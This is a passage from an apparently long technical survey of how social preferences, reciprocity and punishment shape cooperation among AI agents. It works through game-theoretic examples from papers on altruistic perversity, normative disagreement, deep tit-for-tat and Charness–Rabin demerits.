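| 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Expecting a co-player to cooperate makes an agent more willing to cooperate if all its social weight is on the minimum, but less willing if all of it is on the total. The total rises more when the agent helps a defector, which lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the co-player's by 4, than when it helps a cooperator, which lowers its own by 2 and raises the co-player's by 3. An agent with λ = 0.5 and δ = 0 cooperates only if p, the probability that the co-player cooperates, is at most 2/3, so it is most willing to help co-players it expects to defect. At δ = 0.5 the two effects cancel and the belief doesn't matter.

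An agent that puts weight on the total cooperates unconditionally once λ is high enough. Over a hundred rounds with a defector, the agent with λ = 0.9 and δ = 0 earns nothing and the defector earns 500. This is a good result by the agent's own utility, which is 4.5 per round compared with 1.9 for mutual defection, but whoever the agent works for may disagree.

Putting weight on the minimum payoff gives an agent some protection against a co-player that keeps defecting, provided the agent updates its beliefs. Suppose the agent with δ = 1 starts at even odds, as if it had already seen one cooperation and one defection, and adds each move it observes to that count. Its probability p that the co-player will cooperate falls to 1/3 after one defection and 1/4 after two, so it stops cooperating in the third round. Its forecast has changed, but it cares about the co-player as much as before.

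This protection can also prevent mutual cooperation. If two such agents each think the other has a 20% chance of cooperating, both defect and get 1 each, although each would have cooperated with a partner it trusted. If one of them instead puts the chance at 50%, it cooperates and gets 0 while the other defects and gets 5, even though their utility functions are identical.

### Beliefs that confirm themselves

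*Social Preferences and Cooperation* also analyses agents that care about the total payoff, as with δ = 0, but are uncertain about each other's preferences. Each agent knows how much weight it puts on the other's payoff but has to guess the other's weight. The outcome depends on whether greed, the gain from defecting against a cooperator (T − R), exceeds fear, the loss from cooperating against a defector (P − S).

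In the running dilemma, greed is 2 and fear is 1. If agents' weights are spread evenly between 1/4 and 2/3, there is one equilibrium in which all agents follow the same rule, and about 54% of them cooperate. But agents that keep responding to the latest cooperation rate may never settle at such an equilibrium. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* gives an example with payoffs of 10, 5, 1 and 0 in which the equilibrium cooperation rate is 57%, but the rate under this process alternates between 50% and 64%.

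When fear exceeds greed, agents are more willing to cooperate if they expect others to cooperate, so their expectations can be self-fulfilling. With payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −2, an agent that expects cooperation with probability q cooperates if the weight it puts on the other agent's payoff is at least (2 − q)/(2 + q). This cutoff falls from 1 to 1/3 as q rises from 0 to 1. If weights are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, everyone defecting and everyone cooperating are both equilibria, and the agents' beliefs are correct in each.

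In that example the bad equilibrium is fragile. If agents expect 1% cooperation, about 1.5% of them cooperate, and the rate then climbs to 100%. A population with less varied weights gets stuck more easily. If every weight lies between 0.5 and 0.7, nobody cooperates until the expected rate passes 35%, so a small rise from zero changes nothing. Agents from one developer, with similar weights, would be more like this second population. For agents that care mainly about the minimum, expecting others to cooperate encourages cooperation even in the running dilemma, where greed exceeds fear.

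The paper then lets agents doubt their own beliefs. A doubtful agent shifts probability towards less considerate co-players, and the less confident it is, the larger the shift. Below some level of confidence, it stops cooperating even if its original belief was right. For example, suppose a maximin agent starts with p = 0.4, or odds of two to three. If doubt halves those odds, p falls to 0.25, below the 0.29 the agent needs to cooperate. But the paper derives this result from a simplified rule. When greed exceeds fear, the paper's own cutoff formula implies the opposite, that a more pessimistic agent needs less concern for others to cooperate.

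### Who gains from considerate agents

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) states that other rational agents will exploit an unconditional cooperator, lowering its welfare to raise their own. Suppose a large population plays the running dilemma in random pairs, with half the agents always cooperating and half always defecting. The cooperators average 1.5 and the defectors 3, so both groups do better than under universal defection, where the average is 1. If fewer than a third of the agents cooperate, however, the cooperators average less than 1, which leaves them worse off than under universal defection while the defectors still gain.

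Learning agents arrive at similar arrangements. In *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference*, Gao and Ventresca (2026) trained groups of 5 to 20 agents in Harvest and Cleanup and used a network to define whose rewards each agent valued. In one condition, an agent valued another's reward as much as its own only if the two belonged to the same triangle, a set of three agents all linked to one another. Agents outside any triangle valued only their own rewards.

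The self-interested agents collected more apples in both games. In Cleanup, they never cleaned, and they took apples that grew because members of the triangles did. Within each triangle, some members cleaned almost full time while others harvested. In Harvest, each agent could fire a beam that reduced its own reward by 1 and its target's by 50. One member of a triangle typically learned to fire about three times as often as its partners, but the self-interested agents still did better than the triangles. Gao and Ventresca interpret this member's firing as costly punishment on the group's behalf.

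How many others an agent cares about also affects what it does. In a star-shaped network, the central agent valued the rewards of four others, and each of those four valued only the central agent's. In Cleanup, the central agent ended up doing nothing but cleaning in all five training runs. Judging by Gao and Ventresca's index of how rewards are distributed, it typically collected no apples in Cleanup and about 3% of them in Harvest. When Gao and Ventresca instead made agents care about whoever occupied the most central position, the central agent collected the most apples and did almost no cleaning.

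These results don't mean that training failed, because the caring agents were maximising a sum of rewards, which can be high even when their own share is low. They trained alongside the free-riders from the start and had the opportunity to learn a defence, but they mostly learned to accommodate the free-riders.

In some games, an agent benefits from being considerate. *Unilateral Altruism in Network Routing Games with Atomic Players* (2011) finds that when a few large users share a network, a single altruist can greatly increase its own equilibrium payoff, because the others respond to the routes it chooses. This requires the altruist to commit credibly to being altruistic. Altruism has no similar benefit in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where a selfish co-player defects whatever it expects the other player to do.

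### When altruists lower welfare

In all these cases the considerate agents lose something, but the group gains or could gain. By contrast, *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* (Hill, Brown and Paarporn, 2024) studies altruistic perversity, in which a population containing altruists can end up with lower total welfare than an entirely selfish one.

Their example is a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 22 for defecting against a cooperator, 21 for mutual cooperation, 20 for mutual defection and 1 for a lone cooperator. Mutual cooperation is barely better than mutual defection, and a mismatch is a disaster, with a total of 23 for the pair instead of 40 or 42. If a share u of a very large population cooperates and agents meet at random, the average payoff is

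W(u) = 18u² − 17u + 20.

| Share cooperating | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20 |
| 47.2% | 15.99 |
| 60% | 16.28 |
| 94.4% | 20 |
| 100% | 21 |

Selfish agents all defect and get 20. Altruists care only about total welfare, W, so each cooperates if a little more cooperation would raise W and defects if it would lower W. When the level of cooperation is 17/36 (about 47.2%), the slope of W is zero and altruists are indifferent. No one gains by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium, but W is also at its lowest there, 20% below what selfish agents achieve.

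Hill and colleagues prove that perversity can occur in symmetric two-strategy games only if W is convex (curves upwards), which happens when R + P exceeds S + T. In a prisoner's dilemma, perversity also requires the share of altruists to be at least the share of cooperators at which W is lowest. A smaller group of altruists does no harm because its members see that cooperating alone would lower welfare and therefore defect too. The running dilemma does not meet the first condition, since 3 + 1 is less than 0 + 5, so altruists there can only help.

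The bottom of the curve is unstable for learning agents. Hill and colleagues leave stability for later work, but the slope of W on either side of this point shows it. W rises with cooperation at 48%, so altruists learn to cooperate more, and falls with cooperation at 46%, so they learn to cooperate less. Any small disturbance therefore grows, and agents that learn from noisy samples would leave this point almost at once.

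The example has another equilibrium that is nearly as bad and much more durable. Suppose 60% of the agents are altruists who all cooperate, and the selfish 40% defect. W is rising at u = 0.6, so every altruist has a definite reason to keep cooperating, and the selfish agents have no reason to change. The average payoff is 16.28, with 13 for each altruist and 21.2 for each defector. The altruists could raise the average to 20 if they all defected together, but the first ones to switch would lower it. The same problem arises whenever altruists make up between 47.2% and 94.4% of the population.

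What the altruists learn depends on whom they train with. If they train in the mixed population and begin by choosing at random, the selfish agents soon defect, overall cooperation falls to around 30%, and the altruists learn to defect too, so no harm results. If they first train among themselves, they learn to cooperate and get 21 each, which would look good to a developer. But when they then join the selfish 40%, they keep cooperating, and the average payoff drops to 16.28. Putting weight on the minimum payoff would not prevent this, because even a pure maximin agent in this game cooperates whenever it expects at least 49% of the others to cooperate.

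Research on traffic and shared resources has found related effects even when every agent is altruistic. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) studies the price of anarchy, which compares the worst equilibrium with the best possible outcome. Its worst-case measure rises as agents become more altruistic, both in congestion games, where a resource gets slower as more agents use it, and in games where users split a resource's cost. *Bounding the Inefficiency of Altruism Through Social Contribution Games* (2013) notes that a series of papers made this observation for congestion games.

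Concern for others can keep agents stuck in a bad arrangement. Suppose two agents each have a job to run. The first agent's job takes one hour on machine A and three on machine B, and the second agent's takes three on A and one on B. Sharing a machine doubles both times. Each agent starts on its slow machine, for a total of six hours. If the first agent moves to A, its own time falls from three hours to two, but the second agent's rises from three to six. A selfish agent moves anyway, the second agent then switches to B, and each job takes one hour. An agent with δ = 0 and λ above 1/3 stays where it is to spare the other agent the delay. An equally considerate co-player does the same, so the total remains six hours.

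Altruism does not have this effect in every class of games. Chen and colleagues find that it leaves the worst case unchanged in valid utility games, and that their bound for Nash equilibria improves with altruism in linear congestion games where every agent picks one resource from the same list. Agents may also rarely end up in the worst case. In the machine example, though, six hours is a strict equilibrium, so agents that start there and explore one at a time have no reason to leave.

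### Not knowing what others want

So far, the agent has known everyone's payoffs and been unsure only of their behaviour. It may also not know what the others value, or even who they are. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) gives a reinforcement learning agent a probability distribution over value functions. A value function V(s) is the return an agent can expect from state s onwards. The distribution can describe several agents, one agent whose goals are uncertain, or both.

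In the basic version, the agent finishes its task and the others then act in whatever state it leaves behind. On the last step it receives, besides its own reward, a bonus for that final state:

reward = c₁ · own reward + γ · c₂ · F(s).

The caring coefficients c₁ and c₂ set the weight on itself and on the others, and γ is the discount factor. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues offer several versions of F:

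| What the agent considers | F(s) |
|---|---|
| Expected value | Σ P(V) · V(s) |
| Worst case over beliefs | Lowest V(s) among all V with P(V) above 0 |
| Avoiding harm | Σ P(V) · min(V(s), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the initial state |

To focus on the worst-off agent, the maximin objective replaces c₂ · F(s) with the lowest value, over all agents i, of cᵢ · Σⱼ P(Vᵢⱼ) · Vᵢⱼ(s), where Vᵢⱼ is the j-th guess about what agent i values and P(Vᵢⱼ) is the probability that the guess is right.

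The second row and the worst-off formula are easy to confuse because both take a minimum. Suppose the agent can leave a workshop in one of two states. In the first, agent B's value is 10 or 0 with equal probability, because nobody knows which tool B needs, and agent C's value is 4. In the second, B and C each have a value of 3 for certain. The worst case over beliefs is 0 in the first state and 3 in the second, so an agent that guards against it chooses the second. An agent that helps the worst-off chooses the first, because the worst-off agent there is C, whose value of 4 is below B's expected 5 but above the 3 that each would have in the second.

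Taking the worst case over beliefs addresses the agent's ignorance. It resembles a security strategy, except that the agent applies it to someone else's payoff. It ignores how likely each belief is, so a value function with a one-in-a-million chance of being correct counts as much as one that is nearly certain. The worst-off formula addresses inequality between agents. It averages each agent's payoff over beliefs, then takes the minimum across agents.

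That formula also multiplies each agent's value by its coefficient before taking the minimum, so raising an agent's coefficient can lower its priority, the opposite of the intended effect. If two agents have values of 4 and 5 and equal coefficients, the first is worst off. Doubling the first agent's coefficient turns its 4 into 8, so the second agent's 5 becomes the minimum and the second agent gets priority. With negative values, such as the step costs in Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' experiments, a higher coefficient raises an agent's priority as intended.

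Their main test is a grid world in which agents collect wood and a hammer, fetch the only key to a factory, and make a box. In one experiment, both agents act at the same time and the second follows a fixed routine, so only the first learns. With c₁ = 1, the results depend on c₂ as follows:

| Weight on the second agent, c₂ | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total | What the first agent does |
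|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 | Leaves with the key |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 | Returns the key on its way out |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 | Lets the other use the key first |

The first agent loses 1 by returning the key and saves the second 90, so a weight of 1/90 on the second agent's payoff is enough for the first to return it. With a weight above 1, the first agent would also give up 8 so that the second gains 8, which leaves their total unchanged. In Charness–Rabin utility with δ = 0, this weight is λ, which is at most 1.

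When the agents act in sequence, the first agent uses the expected-value bonus and again returns the key whenever c₂ is positive. At higher weights it makes larger sacrifices, such as carrying extra materials to the factory for its successor. The agents' combined reward peaks at an intermediate weight, because above it the first agent does work that the second could do with the same effort or less.

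Another example compares three versions of the bonus. An agent plays with a doll, then leaves it for the next agent, who may come in from any of several entrances. With the expected value, the agent leaves the doll close to most of the entrances. With the worst case, it reduces the distance from the furthest entrance. With the version that only avoids harm, it puts the doll back where it was, since any other place would be worse for someone. When each value function belongs to a different possible user, as here, guarding against the worst-case value function is the same as helping the worst-off user.

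The approach makes the strong assumption that the other agents don't learn or react strategically, so the experiments don't test exploitation. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain how an agent would obtain a realistic distribution, and that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales. The bonus can also discourage the agent from finishing. If others will do badly in every final state, the agent can avoid the penalty by never reaching one. The researchers prove that this doesn't happen when there is no discounting, every step has a cost and some policy is sure to finish.

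### Agents with different ideas of fairness

Agents that know each other's payoffs exactly and care about each other completely can still fail to cooperate if their designers chose different welfare functions. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a version of Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers.

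| | Second agent: Bach | Second agent: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent: Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First agent: Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Bach has the higher total, 5 against 4, but Stravinsky has the higher minimum, 2 against 1. The Nash product is 4 for both, and a shared coin toss between them raises it to 4.5, with expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5. Charness and Rabin's social term is 5 − 4δ for Bach and 4 − 2δ for Stravinsky, so it favours Bach if δ is below 0.5. Suppose that both agents have λ = 1, so neither gives extra weight to its own payoff, but the first has δ = 0.4 and the second has δ = 0.6. If each acts on the outcome it ranks highest, the first goes to Bach, the second goes to Stravinsky, and both get 0.

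Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. It doesn't arise in the prisoner's dilemma as researchers usually study it, because one outcome is clearly the cooperative one. It doesn't have to arise in a symmetric version of the concert game either, where the payoffs are 3 and 2 or 2 and 3. If the agents can toss a fair coin together, every impartial welfare function recommends that they do. In asymmetric games, welfare functions can at least rule out some demands. If the choice is between payoffs of 15 and 10 or payoffs of 1 and 11, no impartial welfare function recommends the second option, although the second agent prefers it.

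To test the problem, they trained agents in four repeated games and compared how the agents played with their training partners (self-play) and with agents from separate training runs (cross-play). They used two kinds of learner. One, LOLA, accounts for how its own behaviour will affect what the other agent learns. The other learns a policy that maximises a chosen welfare function, and a punishment policy that it uses when the co-player defects.

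In the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a coin-collecting dilemma, agents did about as well in cross-play as in self-play. In the two asymmetric games, they did somewhat worse in cross-play when they had the same welfare function and much worse when they had different ones. In one of the asymmetric games, a second coin game, agents sometimes mistook a different idea of fairness for defection and punished it.

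Results in the coin game also depend on which agent holds which welfare function. Stastny and colleagues score results from 0, for a complete breakdown, to 1, for the best outcome under at least one of the welfare functions in use. The score was 0.12 when one agent maximised total welfare and the other a function that penalises inequality, but 0.92 when the two agents swapped functions. This is probably because each agent insisted on the function that favoured itself before the swap, and offered the one that favoured the other agent after it.

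One remedy is to give an agent a set of acceptable welfare functions. The agent starts with one and picks again from the set if the co-player seems to follow a different but reasonable function. It punishes only behaviour that doesn't fit any function it recognises. Making one of the two agents flexible in this way raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was flexible. In the concert game, coordination broke down only when the two agents' sets had no functions in common.

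But flexibility can leave an agent worse off. In the concert game, if the first agent accepts either rule and the second accepts only the minimum, they will end up at Stravinsky, and the first agent will get 2 instead of 4. Each developer therefore has a reason to build a stubborn agent and hope that the other builds a flexible one.

Stastny and colleagues show that this trade-off is not limited to their algorithm. Suppose the first agent's strategy belongs to an equilibrium at Bach and the second agent's to an equilibrium at Stravinsky. The second agent's strategy must keep any first agent to an average of at most 2 a round, or the first agent could gain by departing from the Stravinsky equilibrium. By the same reasoning, the first agent's strategy keeps the second to at most 1. Together they can average at most 2 and 1, which is worse than going to Bach every time. To do better than this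 against strangers, an agent has to use a strategy that isn't part of such an equilibrium, which leaves it open to exploitation.

The experiments have weaknesses. Each agent knew its co-player's rewards exactly, which companies with separate products would rarely allow. In the second coin game, LOLA agents nearly always reached similar, fairly equal outcomes, and Stastny and colleagues labelled some of them "utilitarian" because of small differences. The clearest evidence comes from the learners with explicit welfare functions, but those experiments included only two such functions.

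### Choosing an equilibrium and a prior

Even agents with the same welfare function did slightly worse in cross-play, so agreeing on a function would not solve everything. Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, gives a reason. Clifton treats the release of AI systems as a game between the people or companies that build them, in which each builder chooses a learning algorithm. Ideally the chosen algorithms would maximise some agreed welfare function, and no builder would gain by releasing a different algorithm.

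Repeated games have many equilibria, and several may be equally good by the agreed function. Two developers can each train a population of agents that behaves fairly and stably, yet the two populations may follow different conventions. When agents from different populations interact, each may play its part in a different good equilibrium, and the results can be arbitrarily bad. Studying an agent alone or with copies of itself is therefore not enough to judge it safe.

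Clifton's second problem concerns priors, the beliefs that agents hold before they have evidence about each other. Separately built agents have no reason to share a prior about private information, such as who can make binding commitments, though game theorists usually assume that players do.

Clifton illustrates the danger with a threat. Suppose that giving in would lower the target's payoff by 2 and the threatened action would lower it by 10. The target gives in only if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the threatener has committed to carrying out the threat. The threatener believes that the target puts this chance at 30%, so it commits. The target actually puts it at 10%, so it refuses, and the threatener carries out an action that both wanted to avoid. Sharing either estimate, accurate or not, would have prevented this outcome, because the target would have given in at 30%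 and the threatener would not have made the threat at 10%.

The most complete remedy is for the developers to build one agent together, which removes the strategic problem. They could instead agree on a full set of algorithms that work well with each other. Clifton thinks both may be unrealistic and suggests a narrower agreement that would apply only when the stakes are high. The developers would agree in advance on a bargaining procedure, including a welfare function for comparing proposals, and on a way for their agents to reach a common prior.

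Clifton proposes that developers agree on a formula for measuring how well a belief fits the data that both agents have observed. If the agents disagree, both would adopt whichever belief fits best. Averaging the beliefs that the agents report would not work well, because the target of a threat gains by claiming not to believe it. The formula would not use either agent's report, but the developers would still have to agree on the formula and on when to use it.

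## Making concern for others depend on their conduct

An agent with λ = 0.9 and δ = 0 keeps cooperating with a defector even if it predicts the defection perfectly. A designer can prevent this by reducing the agent's concern for a co-player when that co-player behaves badly. Charness and Rabin model this with a simple version for fitting data and a full version for analysing games.

In the simple version, a person's weight on the other's payoff is ρ when ahead and σ when behind. Both weights fall by θ once the other person has misbehaved, meaning they pursued their own interest at the expense of social welfare. The estimate of θ from the 903 decisions described earlier is about 0.11. (The paper's table gives θ a minus sign, which contradicts the paper's definition.) Misbehaviour lowers ρ from 0.42 to 0.31 and σ from 0.02 to −0.09. In the running prisoner's dilemma example, an agent cooperates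 with a cooperator only if ρ is at least 0.4, so this drop in ρ is enough to end its cooperation.

### Withdrawing help and punishing

The best evidence comes from games that offered the same choice after different events. The chooser could give each player 400, or take 25 less so that the other player got 750.

| What the other player had done first | Chose to help, Barcelona | Chose to help, Berkeley |
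|---|---|---|
| Nothing (had no move) | 48% of 48 | 50% of 32 |
| Gave up a split that left the chooser with 0 | 38% of 84 | 39% of 36 |
| Turned down 550 for each player | 7% of 44 | 18% of 22 |

Charness and Rabin call the drop in the last row "concern withdrawal." The second row shows no sign that kindness earned extra help. Across all the games in which helping was costly, 44% helped a player who had made no move, 36% helped one who had been kind, and 11% helped one who had harmed them. The 11% figure comes from only the 66 decisions in the table. Choosers also decided before learning what the other player had done, assuming their choice would count.

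Active punishment was much rarer. After the other player had turned down 550 each, a third of the choosers who could cut that player's payoff from 750 to 400 at no cost to themselves did so. About the same share did so when the other player had made no move. Even after a greedy move, only 9% and 12% of choosers in two games destroyed a split that gave them 200 and the other player 800, and nobody did so unprovoked. Destroying that split requires a weight below −1/3 on the other's payoff.

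People were harsher when someone had to end up with the least. In one three-person game, the first player could accept 800 for everyone or leave the decision to a chooser, who would then get 400 either way. The chooser could give the first player 100 and a bystander 1,200, or the first player 1,200 and the bystander 200. Of 15 choosers, 80% gave the greedy first player 100, although this lowered both the total and the lowest payoff by 100.

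### Demerits

The full model gives each player m a demerit, dₘ, between 0 and 1. Other players then maximise

(1 − λ) · own payoff + λ · [δ · min(own payoff, πₘ + b·dₘ) + (1 − δ) · (own payoff + Σ max(1 − k·dₘ, 0) · πₘ)],

where the minimum and the sum run over all other players m. The parameter k sets how fast a demerit reduces the weight on that player's payoff in the total. The parameter b makes an undeserving player count as better off than they are, so that they are less likely to count as the worst off. A further parameter, f, subtracts an amount that grows with the demerit and with that player's payoff. If f is 0 and b and k are very large, players maximise the welfare of everyone who deserves it and ignore everyone else.

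Demerits depend on what players do. For each player, the model asks what weight g on social welfare would make that player's strategy the best choice. It compares g with a standard, λ*, the weight that a decent person should have:

demerit = max(λ* − g, 0).

In the running dilemma with δ = 0.5, defecting against a player in good standing makes sense only if g is at most 0.5. If the standard is 0.8, a defector's demerit is at least 0.3, and it can be as high as 0.8 because a completely selfish player would also defect. No weight explains some actions, such as destroying value for everybody. The model leaves the demerit for such actions largely open, and Charness and Rabin admit that they don't know how people interpret them.

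In a reciprocal-fairness equilibrium, each player's strategy is the best one given the others' strategies and demerits, and the demerits are consistent with the strategies. Charness and Rabin prove that every game has at least one such equilibrium, whatever the parameters. They also prove that if λ is at least λ*, every social-welfare equilibrium is a reciprocal-fairness equilibrium. This is because each player's strategy in a social-welfare equilibrium is optimal at weight λ, and when λ is at least λ*, these strategies are consistent with zero demerits for everyone. Zero demerits leave the utilities unchanged, so the strategies remain optimal.

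The second theorem doesn't rule out additional, worse equilibria. Suppose both agents in the dilemma have λ = 0.8 and δ = 0.5, which makes cooperation dominant when there are no demerits. Let λ* also be 0.8, with k = 1 and f = 0. Against a defector, an agent's utilities are:

| | Demerit 0 | Demerit 0.3 | Demerit 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Defect | 1.4 | 1.28 | 1.08 |

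Defecting is better once the co-player's demerit exceeds 0.375. If each agent gives the other a demerit of 0.8, both defect, and each defection is consistent with the selfishness the other agent assumed. Charness and Rabin call such outcomes concern-withdrawal equilibria. These agents are exactly as considerate as two agents who cooperate, and mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium.

They also warn that when λ* is very high, bad equilibria may be the only ones left. That can't happen in this example, because even an agent that cared only about social welfare would cooperate with a cooperator.

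The bad equilibrium depends on an uncharitable reading of defection. A fully considerate agent would also defect against a co-player with a demerit of 0.8, so defecting against such a co-player is not evidence of selfishness. A designer could instead judge each agent by the highest weight that explains its action. If f = 0 and λ is at least λ*, an agent's own λ then always explains its action, so no agent has a demerit in equilibrium and only the social-welfare equilibria remain. A selfish co-player still gets a demerit of 0.3, which is enough to end the agent's cooperation if k is above 1.25.

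### Learning agents that cooperate conditionally

Researchers in machine learning have mostly put reciprocity into an agent's strategy and left its objective alone. The model for this work is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the co-player's last move. In a game like Harvest, however, no single move counts as cooperating or defecting. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, solve this with an agent that works as follows:

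1. Before meeting anyone, it trains with a copy of itself twice. Rewarding each copy with the sum of both rewards produces a cooperative policy, and rewarding each with its own reward produces a selfish one.
2. During play it starts with the cooperative policy. After each move by the co-player, it estimates how much the co-player gained compared with making the cooperative move, and adds this gain to a running debit.
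3. When the debit passes a threshold, it switches to the selfish policy for just long enough that the co-player loses more than it gained.
4. It then clears the debit and cooperates again, whatever the co-player did in the meantime.

In the running dilemma, defecting against a cooperator gains 2 and each round of punishment costs the defector 2, so two rounds are enough to deter a patient co-player, meaning one with a discount factor above about 0.62. Garrido-Merchán gives thresholds of 2/3 for tit-for-tat and 1/2 for grim trigger, which punishes a defection forever. A co-player that always defects gets 5, 1 and 1 in every three rounds, an average of 2.33, compared with 3 from cooperating. The agent gets 0, 1 and 1, slightly less than if it had always defected.

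Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the agent in Coins, a grid game in which a player gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but the other player loses 2 points if the coin is their colour.

| Strategy | Score with a copy of itself | Score against a defector, compared with defecting | Co-player's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
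| Deep tit-for-tat | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |

Grim trigger did badly because it treated any move other than the one it considered cooperative as defection. Deep tit-for-tat compares the values of moves, so it tolerates a co-player that cooperates in a different way. A selfish agent trained against deep tit-for-tat also learned to cooperate, while selfish agents trained against an unconditional cooperator or a defector became exploiters.

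An agent can punish in this way without caring less about its co-player. With λ = 0.8 and δ = 0.5, each round of defecting against a defector lowers the agent's utility by 0.6. If the co-player then starts cooperating, the agent gains 2.2 in every later round. A considerate agent can therefore punish to bring about later cooperation, and it has reason to stop if the co-player never responds. With demerits, however, an agent that has withdrawn its concern defects even in the last round, when punishment can no longer change the co-player's behavior.

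*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor that works without seeing its co-player's rewards. The agent predicts how the co-player will respond to each action the agent might take, then guesses what the result is worth to the co-player by swapping the roles in its own value estimates. Its cooperative policy adds this guess to the agent's own value, and its punishing policy subtracts it. When the co-player's moves have harmed it too much, the agent punishes for a fixed number of steps, then cooperates again.

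In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, two ordinary self-interested learners earned a total of 2 per round. When one of them faced the new agent, the total was 5.99 out of a possible 6, even when both learned from scratch together. A version of the agent that could only cooperate earned 0.7 per round while its co-player earned 3.7. The method is limited to two players. The role swap assumes that both face the same kind of game, though it also worked when the two had different payoffs ranked in the same order.

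Language models can learn similar behaviour. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* describes agents that, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperate with copies of themselves and with cooperators, and defect against defectors.

### Agreements backed by punishment

Developers can extend this approach from one agent's strategy to an agreement. They choose a welfare function, train their agents to maximise it, and have each agent punish departures from it. Stastny and colleagues built their welfare-maximising learners by replacing the sum of rewards in deep tit-for-tat with a chosen welfare function. They define a norm as a set of compliant policies, a rule for detecting violations, and the punishments for them.

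The choice of welfare function affects whether punishment can sustain the agreement. An agent has no selfish reason to stay in an agreement that gives it less than it would get while being punished. In Cleanup, for example, punishment can't make a self-interested agent clean full-time, because an agent that collects no apples has none to lose. An agreement based on the minimum payoff or the Nash product gives every agent something to lose, provided there are enough apples for all. An agreement based on total welfare could do the same if the agents took turns cleaning or gave the cleaner a share of the reward.

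### Bad luck and inability

All of these methods have to infer conduct from limited evidence. *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) presents an agent for games in which it can't see what its co-player does. The agent cooperates as long as its average reward stays above a threshold set between its reward from mutual cooperation and its reward when exploited. The rule takes little compute, and in the long run the agent cooperates with cooperators but not with defectors.

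But it can't distinguish an unlucky partner from a cheat. In the running dilemma, the bar lies between 0 and 3. If it is 2.7, a partner who always tries to cooperate but fails one time in ten leaves the agent's average payoff right at the bar. Lowering the bar to 2.1 protects that partner, but also lets a cheat defect in 29% of rounds without consequences and average 3.58.

The agent can also be slow to notice defection. Peysakhovich and Lerer tested it in a version of the video game Pong where a player who scored a point gained 1 and the opponent lost 2. Against a defector, the agent scored 4.6 less than another defector would have, about as well as deep tit-for-tat, which scored 5.2 less. They then changed the opponent's loss to 20 with a probability of one in ten. The expected loss was the same, but the agent now often noticed the defection too late and scored 12.2 less. Deep tit-for-tat,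 which judges each move by its expected effect, scored 3.1 less.

Judging moves by their expected effects avoids punishing bad luck, but it can still punish inability. Suppose a partner in Cleanup has a broken cleaning tool and harvests apples instead. Deep tit-for-tat compares the partner's reward with that of a partner that cleans, so it records a gain for the partner and eventually punishes it. Charness and Rabin's demerits can also penalize a player who had no alternative, even though they compare an action only with the player's other options. When a player has a single option, every weight from 0 to 1 explains the action, so their definition permits the maximum demerit. Judging by the highest weight removes this flaw too, as long as the agent knows what its co-player could do.

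### Spirals of withdrawal

Punishment can look like misconduct to the agent that receives it. Suppose two copies of the deep tit-for-tat agent play the running dilemma with a threshold below 2, and one defects by accident. The second punishes it for two rounds. The first treats the first of these defections as a new offence and begins its own two rounds of punishment one round later. When the second cooperates again, it meets a defection and starts another punishment. The two never return to mutual cooperation, and each averages a payoff of 2 per round instead of 3. A threshold above 2 doesn't trigger punishment after one accident, but the debit doesn't fade, so a later accident can start the same cycle.

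One remedy is to judge a refusal to help by the reputation of the agent who was refused. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, using a game where agents can help one another and rate each other's conduct. If ratings depend only on the last action, an agent that refuses to help a defector damages its own reputation. If they also depend on the recipient's reputation, they can allow justified punishment. Lin and colleagues trained a self-interested agent to join a population with such rules, and it reached 99% of the payoff from full cooperation. Standard learning methods produced agents that treated everyone alike. However, the population's rules were fixed, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would develop good rules together.

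Forgiveness also limits spirals. Charness and Rabin's model describes a single game, so a designer has to add a rule for how demerits fade. With the weights in the table above, an agent that halves a demerit of 0.8 each round will defect for two rounds and then cooperate. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a set of test environments, includes agents that remember only a limited number of past moves, increase their sanctions after repeated defection, and ease them when cooperation returns. The outcome-based agent from the Pong test forgives sooner if its partner gives it extra reward, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize".

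### From withdrawn concern to spite

An agent that has withdrawn its concern is indifferent to its co-player's payoff. If the weight on that payoff falls below zero, the agent gains from harming the co-player. Charness and Rabin's model allows a negative weight when f is positive, and so does the simple version when θ exceeds ρ or σ.

Even a slightly negative weight can be dangerous when an agent can do great harm at little loss to itself. In the version of Harvest described earlier, firing a beam lowers the shooter's payoff by 1 and the target's by 50. An agent that subtracts more than a fiftieth of its co-player's payoff from its own will fire whenever it can, and if two such agents each fire once, each loses 51. The weight of −0.09 fitted to Charness and Rabin's participants is beyond this threshold of −0.02, though most of those participants declined to punish.

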